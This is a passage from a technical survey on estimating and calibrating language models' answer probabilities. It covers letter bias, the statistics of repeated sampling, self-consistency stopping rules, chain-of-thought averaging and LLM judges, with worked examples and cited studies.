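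Zheng and colleagues also propose PriDe, a method that needs less computation, which estimates the letter preference and divides it out. In the example, A has probability 0.778 in one order and 0.609 in the other, and B has 0.222 and 0.391. The geometric means are 0.688 and 0.295, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3, the letter preference. Dividing 0.778 by 0.7 and 0.222 by 0.3 and rescaling returns exactly 0.6 and 0.4. The result is exact because the example satisfies PriDe's assumption that the letter preference does not depend on which option stands under the letter. PriDe needs several orders for only a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and applies the average preference from that sample to the rest. It does not require the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the preference again when the subject matter changes.

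Whether to remove the preference depends on what we are estimating. If we want to predict how often a deployed model will choose A from a fixed list, the preference belongs in the estimate because it is part of the answer distribution. It is an error when we are estimating the probability that an answer is correct or that an event will occur, and a student model trained on uncorrected labels could learn it.

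### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Even a well-corrected letter distribution may not match what the model goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter at the first position with the option chosen in the full reply, for six instruction-tuned models. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. The results for MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, were:

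| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The discarded probability is part of the explanation. When a model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure" or a refusal, it puts little probability on any letter, but the method still ranks the letters by what is left. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, yet the method reports a preferred letter for all of them.

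The prompt can also distort the probabilities of the option letters. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question answered "C", the largest Llama 2 model had C as its most probable first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt instead told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly. A sample answer is therefore risky for questions of opinion, where no answer is correct.

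Across ten random orderings of each question's options, written answers were also more consistent than first-token answers in five of the six models. The follow-up study *Look at the Text* (2024) again found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first-token answers agreed with its written ones.

These are old models, and newer ones more reliably follow an instruction to reply with one letter. The problem returns when the prompt invites an explanation. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five newer small models to reason before answering science questions and took the first character as the answer. Measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14% on average, but recovered fully when the researchers read the letter after the reasoning. Anyone using first-token probabilities can test for this by generating a few hundred full replies and counting how often the final answer matches the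 letter with the highest first-token probability.

### Probabilities stated in the prompt

Lovering and colleagues tested whether token probabilities match the odds implied by the prompt. In one example, a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model completes a sentence about the colour of the marble someone draws. The correct probability for red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

Wagner and Abend's argument about the coin offers a defence, since always saying red gives a model the best chance of naming the right colour. The defence is weaker here than for an ordinary question, because Lovering and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to match their output to the numbers. It also cannot explain why the order and names of the colours mattered, since these should affect neither a good guess nor a good estimate of the chances. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o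 mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers they tried, even when there were more white marbles. With white first, it tended to choose the more numerous colour.

They also compared the models with a fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous option and 30% to the other, whatever the numbers. The rule came closer to the right probabilities than any of the 12 instruction-tuned models, both for marbles and for short stories with the same structure. Instruction tuning helped the models recognise the valid answers. In the marble task, it raised the share of probability on the two colours from 0.39 to 0.99 for Gemma 2 9B. But it also made the models put too much of that probability on one colour, and the entropy of the marble distributions fell by half a bit on average (a fair coin has one bit).

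Jang and colleagues found a similar result when they asked models to draw answers from a stated distribution. If the prompt already gives the probabilities, calculating with them is safer than estimating them from the option tokens' logits.

### Why later training sharpens the distribution

Pretraining and reinforcement learning push the logits in different directions. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually came next. If option i is correct at rate qᵢ and the model gives it probability pᵢ, training on the correct answers pushes the option's logit in proportion to

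qᵢ − pᵢ

This is zero when the probabilities equal the rates, so a calibrated model stays as it is. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes the logit in proportion to

pᵢ · (qᵢ − r)

where r = Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ is the average reward. An option that is correct more often than the model's average answer gains, and one that is correct less often loses. In the running example, a perfectly calibrated model has r = 0.509:

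| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and rate of being correct | 0.667 | 0.245 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Push from cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push from reward | +0.105 | −0.065 | −0.025 | −0.016 |

The push towards A stops only when A has all the probability. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three stages of one model to see whether the type of loss matters. The base model (Mistral 7B) and a version taught only to imitate good replies were both trained with a proper loss, and both were better calibrated than a third version also trained with direct preference optimisation. This method raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the other, and its loss is not proper. The comparison fits the theory, but it covers a single model family and measures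 calibration from the shares of sampled answers, not from letter probabilities. A proper loss also guarantees a match only with the training data, so a model trained to imitate only confident replies learns to be confident.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of their base models became better calibrated with size, but suggested that reinforcement learning collapses the predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. A single temperature, 2.5, largely restored calibration after this training on three different tests, though they warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could correct. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, later training worsened the model's calibration but not its knowledge, since the versions before and after it did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI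 tried. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that training on human feedback generally made Llama 2 70B's probabilities less well calibrated and less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same pattern in newer models. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models from four recent families on MMLU and found the post-trained ones consistently overconfident. Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.237 after instruction tuning, and GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.212 on a set of medical questions. They reduced these figures to 0.086 and 0.070 without using the correct answers, by choosing a temperature that brought each model's confidence close to that of a base model on questions where the two agreed. This works only because the base model's probabilities are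 informative. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the Llama 3.1 8B base model is well calibrated on MMLU but its post-trained versions are significantly overconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, in September 2026, still describe this as the normal result of later training. They give two causes besides the reward for correct answers. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them favour guessing. Chat models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The measurements come mostly from open models of moderate size.

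Sharpening leaves little probability for the options a model does not choose, and how that remainder is distributed may reflect the model more than the question. Song and Park measured how evenly three instruction-tuned models spread the leftover probability over the three rejected options. On individual questions, the correlation between models was close to zero. If one model had a single strong runner-up, another was no more likely to have one. A student model trained on these probabilities as labels would learn the small ones along with the answer.

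## Repeated sampling and its statistical error

Repeated sampling works even when a model's operator hides the token probabilities. If each reply is a single letter, sampling at temperature 1 estimates the option-token probabilities that can be computed exactly from the logits. The estimates therefore include any overconfidence in those probabilities, plus random error.

### The estimate and its standard error

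If xᵢ of n replies choose option i, the estimated probability is p̂ᵢ = xᵢ / n. This is right on average if the replies are independent, so each question should go into a new conversation where the model cannot see its earlier answers. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

SE = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n)

In the running example, where A to D have probabilities 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033, it comes to:

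| Replies | SE for A | SE for B | SE for C | SE for D | Chance that D never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.057 | 71% |
| 30 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 3% |

Halving the error requires four times as many replies, and reducing it to 0.01 for option A requires about 2,200 replies. Option D has the smallest error in absolute terms, but even with 100 replies its error is more than half of its probability.

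The formula contains the true probability, which we don't know, so in practice we put the estimate in its place. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses to analyse majority voting, avoids this:

P(|p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any probability and any number of replies, but it is conservative. It requires 185 replies to be 95% sure that an estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, while the standard error suggests that about 85 are enough for option A.

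### Options that never appear

If D is missing from 30 replies, its estimated probability and standard error are both zero, wrongly suggesting that the model is certain never to answer D. An upper bound is more informative. An option with probability u stays unseen through n replies with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives roughly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 replies without a D, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 0.10.

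The rule assumes that we fixed n in advance and are asking about one particular option. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, derive a bound that covers every unseen option at once, however often we check the count. The bound is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ⁿ / u is at most the chosen error rate. With 30 replies and an error rate of 5%, it is about 0.15.

From n samples, we can learn almost nothing about probabilities far below 1/n, because the count is nearly always zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that we cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰ when the count is zero. They study how often random prompts lead small models to a rare output. Their best methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts that make the output more likely and then reweights the results. These methods need access to the model's internals,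 and anyone with that access can read an option's probability directly if the prompt is fixed.

A common way to avoid zeros is smoothing, which adds a constant α to every count. With K options, the estimate becomes

p̂ᵢ = (xᵢ + α) / (n + αK)

With α = 1, the earlier batch of fourteen As, five Bs, one C and no D gives 0.625, 0.250, 0.083 and 0.042. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary reply for each option, which pulls every estimate towards an equal share. Averaged over many batches of twenty, A comes out at 0.597 instead of 0.667, and D at 0.069, about twice its true probability, but the estimates vary less from batch to batch. The two effects almost cancel here. The expected squared error, summed over the options, is 0.0242 with smoothing and 0.0246 without. Smoothing is therefore useful mainly where an estimate of zero would cause problems. For example, a logarithmic score gives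 an infinite penalty when an option with estimated probability zero turns out to be correct.

### Why entropy comes out too low

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer A or B, so that its entropy is ln 2 = 0.693, and we ask it twice. Half the time the two replies agree and the estimated entropy is 0, and otherwise it is 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value. Small samples underestimate the model's entropy on average, and options that never appear in the sample add nothing to the estimate.

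The entropy of the observed shares in the batch of twenty is 0.746, below the true value of 0.887. The Miller–Madow correction, which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) describes, adds (K − 1) / 2n and raises the estimate to 0.821. Smoothing also raises it, but the same paper warns that when there are many possible answers, the choice of α almost completely determines the result.

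Another correction uses the share of replies whose answer appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of answers not yet seen. In the batch, only C appeared once, so the estimate is 1/20 = 0.05, while the true probability of the unseen option D is 0.033. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks the observed shares accordingly, gives extra weight to rare answers, and estimates the entropy at 0.847. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested such corrections on open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers is unknown. They asked five models for ten replies to each question and compared the results with an estimate from a hundred replies and their probabilities. The uncorrected entropy was too low on average. The Chao–Shen estimator had a smaller squared error than the uncorrected estimate in every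 combination of model and dataset, and their own variant had a smaller error still.

### Settings that change the quantity being estimated

More replies reduce random error, but they can't correct for a setting that changes the answer distribution. Many studies sample at temperature 0.7, which changes the probabilities in the running example to 0.780, 0.187, 0.022 and 0.011. Extra replies would then only bring the estimate for A closer to 0.780. At temperature zero, every reply is the same apart from numerical noise. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, used temperature zero to compare models' most likely answers. They added runs at temperature 1 because temperature zero doesn't show the distribution.

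Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, only A and B remain in the example because they have a combined probability of 0.912. The model then answers A 73% of the time and B 27%, and C and D never appear, however many replies are sampled.

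The estimate also depends on the rule that assigns each reply to an option. A program that takes the first capital letter would count "A common mistake is to choose B; the answer is C" as a vote for A. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) treats 26 and 26.00 as the same number so that formatting differences are not counted as uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues call the rule a collapsing function. For trivia, they use a language model to reduce each reply to a short answer and then judge which answers mean the same, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" count together. An option's probability is the total probability of all the replies assigned to it, so a different rule can give a different distribution.

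Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a model to answer a survey question, using 32 million simulated replies from ten open models. One method blocks every token that would not spell a valid option. Another lets the model write freely and then has it classify its own text. Blocking predicted individual people's votes slightly better in three election surveys, but classification did slightly better on questions about social change. Blocking also prevents refusals, so, like rescaling the letter probabilities, it hides how often the model would not have answered.

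Without blocking, we have to decide how to handle refusals and unreadable replies. If 40 of 100 replies are refusals and we drop them, the standard error for A rises from 0.047 to 0.061, and the estimate covers only the cases where the model answers. Reporting "no answer" as an extra category keeps the dropped replies in the estimate. Other filters also narrow what the estimate covers. When Nakkiran and colleagues asked for a bare answer to a maths problem, some models reasoned first anyway, so they excluded replies with more than 15 characters before the first line break. Their results for that format therefore apply only to immediate answers.

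### Repeating one prompt or varying it

Repeating an identical prompt captures only the randomness of sampling. The model discussed earlier called a comment "offensive" with probability 0.778 when that label was option A and 0.391 when it was option B. A thousand replies with the label as A would give about 0.778 with a standard error of 0.013, but this precise estimate applies to only one order of the options. A hundred replies split evenly between the two orders would estimate the average, 0.585, with a standard error of 0.045.

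Varying the order of the options captures the preference for letters and positions, and paraphrasing captures sensitivity to wording. Two orders can cover all the possibilities, but paraphrases are always a sample from many possible wordings, so their number matters. Suppose the probability of A averages 0.667 over all reasonable paraphrases and varies between them with a standard deviation σ of 0.10. With V paraphrases and m replies to each, the error in the estimated average is

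SE = √(σ² / V + w / (Vm))

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the paraphrases, here 0.212. A budget of 100 replies then gives:

| Paraphrases | Replies to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.047 |

Using a new wording for every reply gives the smallest error, but then we can't tell whether two answers differ because of the wording or because of random sampling. With ten replies to each of ten wordings, we can separate the two effects, though the estimate is slightly less precise. Someone who wants to predict a deployed system that always uses the same prompt should repeat that prompt.

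Varying the prompt has an uneven effect. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared five replies to one prompt with one reply to each of five paraphrases, scoring each set of answers against the distribution of human survey responses. With no demographic description in the prompt, the average scores over five models and three surveys were almost identical, at 64.0 and 64.1 out of 100, but for one Claude model on a survey about science and health they were 59.5 and 66.2. Ahnert and colleagues changed the format of the options, using letters or full text and reversing the order. When they blocked invalid answers, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters answered fairly consistently across the formats (kappa 0.74), while models with 1 to 3 billion were much less consistent (kappa 0.18).

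### Agreement as a confidence score

Self-consistency means sampling several replies, usually with reasoning, and taking the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) to improve accuracy. Sampling 40 replies per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The replies should count equally, because more probable replies already appear more often. Weighting each reply by its probability as well gave an accuracy of only 59.9%.

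They also found that the share of replies agreeing with the majority tracked accuracy closely, so that share can serve as a confidence score. According to *Mirror-Consistency* (2024), it is the most common score based on sampling. Changing the temperature or the truncation had little effect on the accuracy of the majority answer. The score may be less robust, since a lower temperature can increase the majority answer's share without changing the answer.

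With few replies, agreement (the share of replies that give the most common answer) is biased upwards because we pick that answer after seeing the counts. If two options are equally likely, agreement across five replies averages 0.69, although each option's probability is 0.5. Five replies also allow very few distinct scores, since with four options the counts can form only six patterns, from all five agreeing to a 2–1–1–1 split. A model that answers A with probability 0.667 gives A all five times in about 13% of batches.

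Such coarse scores can still pick out some errors. Arana and colleagues used the entropy of five replies sampled at temperature 0.7 to predict mistakes by two OpenAI and two Anthropic models. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across the models and was 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. The evidence is limited for accurate models. GPT-4o made so few mistakes on the 130 prompts that the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.51 to 0.77.

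*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, collected up to 100 replies per question and simulated smaller batches from them. Both ECE and AUROC improved with more replies, but most of the improvement came within the first 10 to 20. That many replies is enough to measure calibration over a whole dataset, because random errors on different questions partly cancel, but too few to estimate the distribution on any one question accurately, since ten replies leave an error of 0.15 on option A.

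### Stopping when the leader is clear

If the first few replies all agree, more may not be worth paying for. The rule proposed by Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, looks only at the counts of the two most common answers, v₁ and v₂. It treats every split between them as equally likely beforehand, so that after the replies the leader's share of the pair follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes 0.95. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes that probability as

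P(leader ahead) = 1 − I₁⸝₂(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. Four identical replies give 0.969, so the rule stops there. If the runner-up has one vote the leader needs six, and if it has two the leader needs eight. Over 17 datasets and three models, this took 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed budget, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%.

The rule's error rate can exceed 5% despite the 0.95 threshold, because the rule checks after every reply. If two options are equally likely, it declares a leader after four replies one time in eight, and it may also declare one after later replies. An alternative rule stops when all replies in a recent window agree. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that this rule ignores the overall counts.

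Ota and colleagues' method keeps its error guarantee whenever sampling stops. For a candidate answer r chosen in advance and its closest rival a, it tracks a quantity that works like a gambler's winnings:

E = (1 + λ)^N(r) · (1 − λ)^N(a)

The N terms are the two counts, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the stake. If r is no more common than a, the winnings do not grow on average, and the chance that they ever reach 60 is at most 1/60. The method averages the winnings over several stakes and stops when the average reaches 60 and the unseen options are provably rarer than r. These conditions keep the overall error rate below 5%. With fourteen As and five Bs, even the best stake gives only 9.2, so the method continues, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues' rule would already have stopped. In the running example, reaching 60 typically takes about 40 replies. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse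 square of the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

The method certifies the model's most common answer, which may still be wrong. Another method, the Martingale Majority Certificate, certifies that an answer has more than half of the probability (*Adaptive Self-Consistency*, 2026), so it could never certify a leading answer with 45%.

These stopping rules are all designed to find the most common answer, and they distort the estimated share of each answer. In the example, about 20% of runs under Aggarwal and colleagues' rule would stop after four identical replies and record a probability of 1. Fixing the number of replies in advance avoids this distortion when the goal is to estimate the whole distribution.

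### When sampled answers are calibrated

In the most extensive study, Nakkiran and colleagues compared sampled shares with accuracy across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. They found that only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Among those models, size made no clear difference to calibration, and even models with under a billion parameters did well, whereas size did make a difference in Kadavath and colleagues' results for letter probabilities. When post-trained models were miscalibrated, they were typically overconfident.

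Their explanation rests on a theorem about adjustments that raise or lower the probability of every text expressing the leading answer, based only on that answer's share. The shares are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the model's average prediction loss. In the earlier example, where answers with a 70% share are right 60% of the time, lowering the share to 60% would reduce the loss by about 0.023 per question.

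The explanation also requires that a model can predict its own answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's sampled answers from the question alone, using five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of reply on school maths problems. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle it can indicate whether the shares of a base model's sampled answers are trustworthy on questions that nobody has marked. But the link between predictability and calibration is partly conjecture, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text is misleading.

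The results also cover only the share of the leading answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the whole distribution to be calibrated, because there are too many possible adjustments for pretraining to learn them all. A soft label uses every option's probability, so it may be poor even if the leading answer's share is calibrated.

Base models that reasoned before answering school maths problems were instead underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the samples because different lines of reasoning led to different answers.

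## When the model reasons before it answers

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model first samples a chain and then samples an answer given that chain. The token probabilities at the answer position measure only the uncertainty in the second step.

### An average over chains

If x is the question, r a chain and y an option, the answer distribution is

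p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The model's overall probability for an option y, given a prompt x, is the average of the option's probability after each possible reasoning chain, weighted by how likely the model is to write that chain. The softmax at the answer position gives only p(y | x, r), the probability after the one chain r that the model happened to write. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) likewise point out in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that one reply does not show how much support an answer would get from the other chains.

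Suppose a question has two options. In 70% of chains the reasoning favours A, which then has probability 0.99 at the answer position. In the other 30% the reasoning favours B, and A has probability 0.01. The probability that the model answers A is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

Any single readout is either 0.99 or 0.01, while the probability in the answer distribution is 0.696, so the total variation distance between them is 0.294 or 0.686. Capping extreme labels at 0.95, for example, would make them less extreme but would not recover the 0.696.

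Letter probabilities read with reasoning switched off describe the model in that mode, and they can be wrong for a system that reasons before it answers. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability that a model gives an answer without thinking from the answer's average probability over the same model's reasoning chains.

A single chain at temperature zero can also give a misleading picture of the model's answers. Suppose seven chains with probability 0.1 each lead to A, and one chain with probability 0.3 leads to B. The most probable chain gives B, although the model answers A 70% of the time. Arzhantsev and colleagues use this distinction between the most probable chain and the most probable answer to criticise methods that favour complete replies with high probability. In this example, squaring the probability of each complete reply and rescaling would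 raise B from 0.3 to 0.56. Squaring and rescaling the two answers' total probabilities would instead raise A from 0.7 to 0.84.

### Averaging the readouts or counting the answers

With several chains, we can count the final answers, as in ordinary repeated sampling, or read the softmax after each chain and average the probabilities. Both estimates are right on average. (Averaging the logits instead would not be: in the two-option example it would give A about 0.86.)

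The two methods differ in their random error. Let pᵣ be the probability of A after chain r, and p its average over chains. The variance of one counted answer splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)] + Var(pᵣ)

E[pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)] is the variance from drawing the letter, and Var(pᵣ) is the variance from drawing the chain. Averaging the readouts removes the first term because it replaces a randomly drawn letter with its known probability. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies it to a measure of how far apart two models are, and proves that it keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance. *Why think step by step?* (2023) describes an estimator that samples intermediate steps, reads the target's probability after them and averages the results.

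In the example the split is 0.2116 = 0.0099 + 0.2017, so averaging removes about 5% of the variance. With 30 chains, the standard error falls from 0.084 to 0.082, which is worth about one and a half extra chains. The saving grows when the chains leave the answer open. In this table, 70% of chains still favour A and 30% favour B, but with different strength:

| Probability of the favoured option after each chain | p(A) | Variance, counting | Variance, averaging | Reduction |
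|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 0.212 | 0.202 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.660 | 0.224 | 0.134 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.620 | 0.236 | 0.076 | 68% |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.244 | 0.034 | 86% |

If every chain led to the same probabilities, one readout would be exact.

The average covers only the chains that the model wrote. About 17% of the time, all five chains favour A and the average readout is 0.99. Sampling more chains makes this less likely but doesn't improve the model's answers. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates estimation error, which depends on the number of samples and how confidence is computed, from model error, which sampling cannot reduce.

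### What the answer token measures after a chain

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) traced how the distribution over answers changes while a model reasons. They took one reasoning chain for each of 100 multiple-choice questions and stopped it at successive tokens or sentences. At each stop they sampled 200 continuations for every likely next token and recorded the final answers. The shares of A, B, C and D stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few "forking points", sometimes after a single token. The random variation in the shares shrank almost exactly with the square root of the number of continuations, as the usual sampling formula predicts. Both models they tested had 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

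Once a chain has passed its last forking point, little remains for the answer token to decide. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. The token's probability then reflects how well the answer fits the chain, whether or not the chain is right. They tested models that answer questions about images, and measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, were:

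| Version | Accuracy of one reply | Ratio for answer probability | Ratio for agreement among ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

The answers improved, but their probabilities became almost useless for finding the errors. Reasoning did not always improve the ratio for agreement, which fell from 0.525 to 0.264 when the prompted model identified pet breeds, a task in which reasoning also slightly reduced accuracy.

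To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the predicted answer in the reasoning chain and recomputed that answer's probability. On questions that require outside knowledge, the ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it to only 0.210. Much of the apparent confidence therefore came from text in which the model had already named its answer. The results were less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens did considerable damage.

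Text-only models show a similar effect. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with reasoned ones for seven models on MMLU. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE rose in five models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o's improvement seems to come from its higher accuracy. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, ECE rose in all seven models, including from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

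### Questions on which people disagree

For questions without a single right answer, a chain of thought can bring a model's probabilities closer to human opinion on average without giving much information about the less popular options. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets in which 100 people had answered each question, for example whether one sentence follows from another. It compared the option probabilities of seven reasoning models before and after the chain. The probabilities moved closer to the distribution of human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset.

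They then gave each model chains written by the others. On one dataset, the choice of chain explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy. It explained only 8.7% of the variance in distance from the human distribution, while the choice of model reading the chain explained 83.3%. The chain thus determines which option ranks first, but the distribution as a whole depends mostly on the model. Their main results do not use the standard softmax, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with it. In soft labels, the small probabilities after a chain may therefore depend more on the teacher than on the arguments in its reasoning.

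Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers with chat models built on the same base models. Both predicted how people would label hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On items that divided the annotators, the models trained on checkable answers predicted the share choosing each label more accurately than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But prompting the chat models to reason improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons. The less accurate estimates may therefore come from training on questions with one correct answer rather than from reasoning itself.

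### Judges that give scores

Developers often use a language model as a judge that scores other models' replies, say from 1 to 9. The scores are ordered numbers, so their distribution has a mean. Suppose a judge gives each of two replies a 7 with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 gives the first an 8 and the second a 6. The most likely score, or mode, is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6.

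*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of replies for which human preferences were known. The mean of a judge's score distribution matched those preferences better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the advantage came from pairs on which the modes tied. When GPT-4o scored replies separately without reasoning, its modes tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the mean was 72% accurate on those pairs. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually outperform the single most likely score.

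Reasoning reduced this advantage by narrowing the distribution. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark shows the cost:

| Score used | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Mean | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Across all judges, using the mean without reasoning was better in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. Reasoning generally helped when the judge chose the better of two replies instead of scoring them, except for GPT-4o on one benchmark.

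Wang and colleagues had the judges write a brief explanation by greedy decoding, so each readout came from one chain. The average over many chains could still be wide even if each readout is narrow, but they did not test whether averaging would restore the lost spread. Longer reasoning may also help enough to outweigh the loss. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that models in thinking mode are more accurate judges than the same kind of model without it, scoring 84.45 against 75.57 on a multilingual benchmark. A narrow distribution is therefore a reason to sample more chains before giving up on reasoning.

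### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Each extra reply takes a lot of compute when the reasoning chains are long, so it is useful to know how well a few replies can estimate uncertainty. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks with three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They generated ten replies per question, each with a stated confidence, and repeatedly drew batches of one to eight from these to simulate smaller sampling budgets.

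The comparison covers three scores for the most common answer, with ties broken at random. Self-consistency is the share of replies that give that answer. Verbalised confidence is the average confidence stated in those replies. The combined score is the average of the two. For example, if two replies agree and state 90% and 80% confidence, the combined score is (1 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.925. If they disagree and the tie-break selects the answer with 90% stated confidence, the combined score is (0.5 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.70.

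The average AUROC in each domain was:

| Score | Replies | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalised confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
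| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

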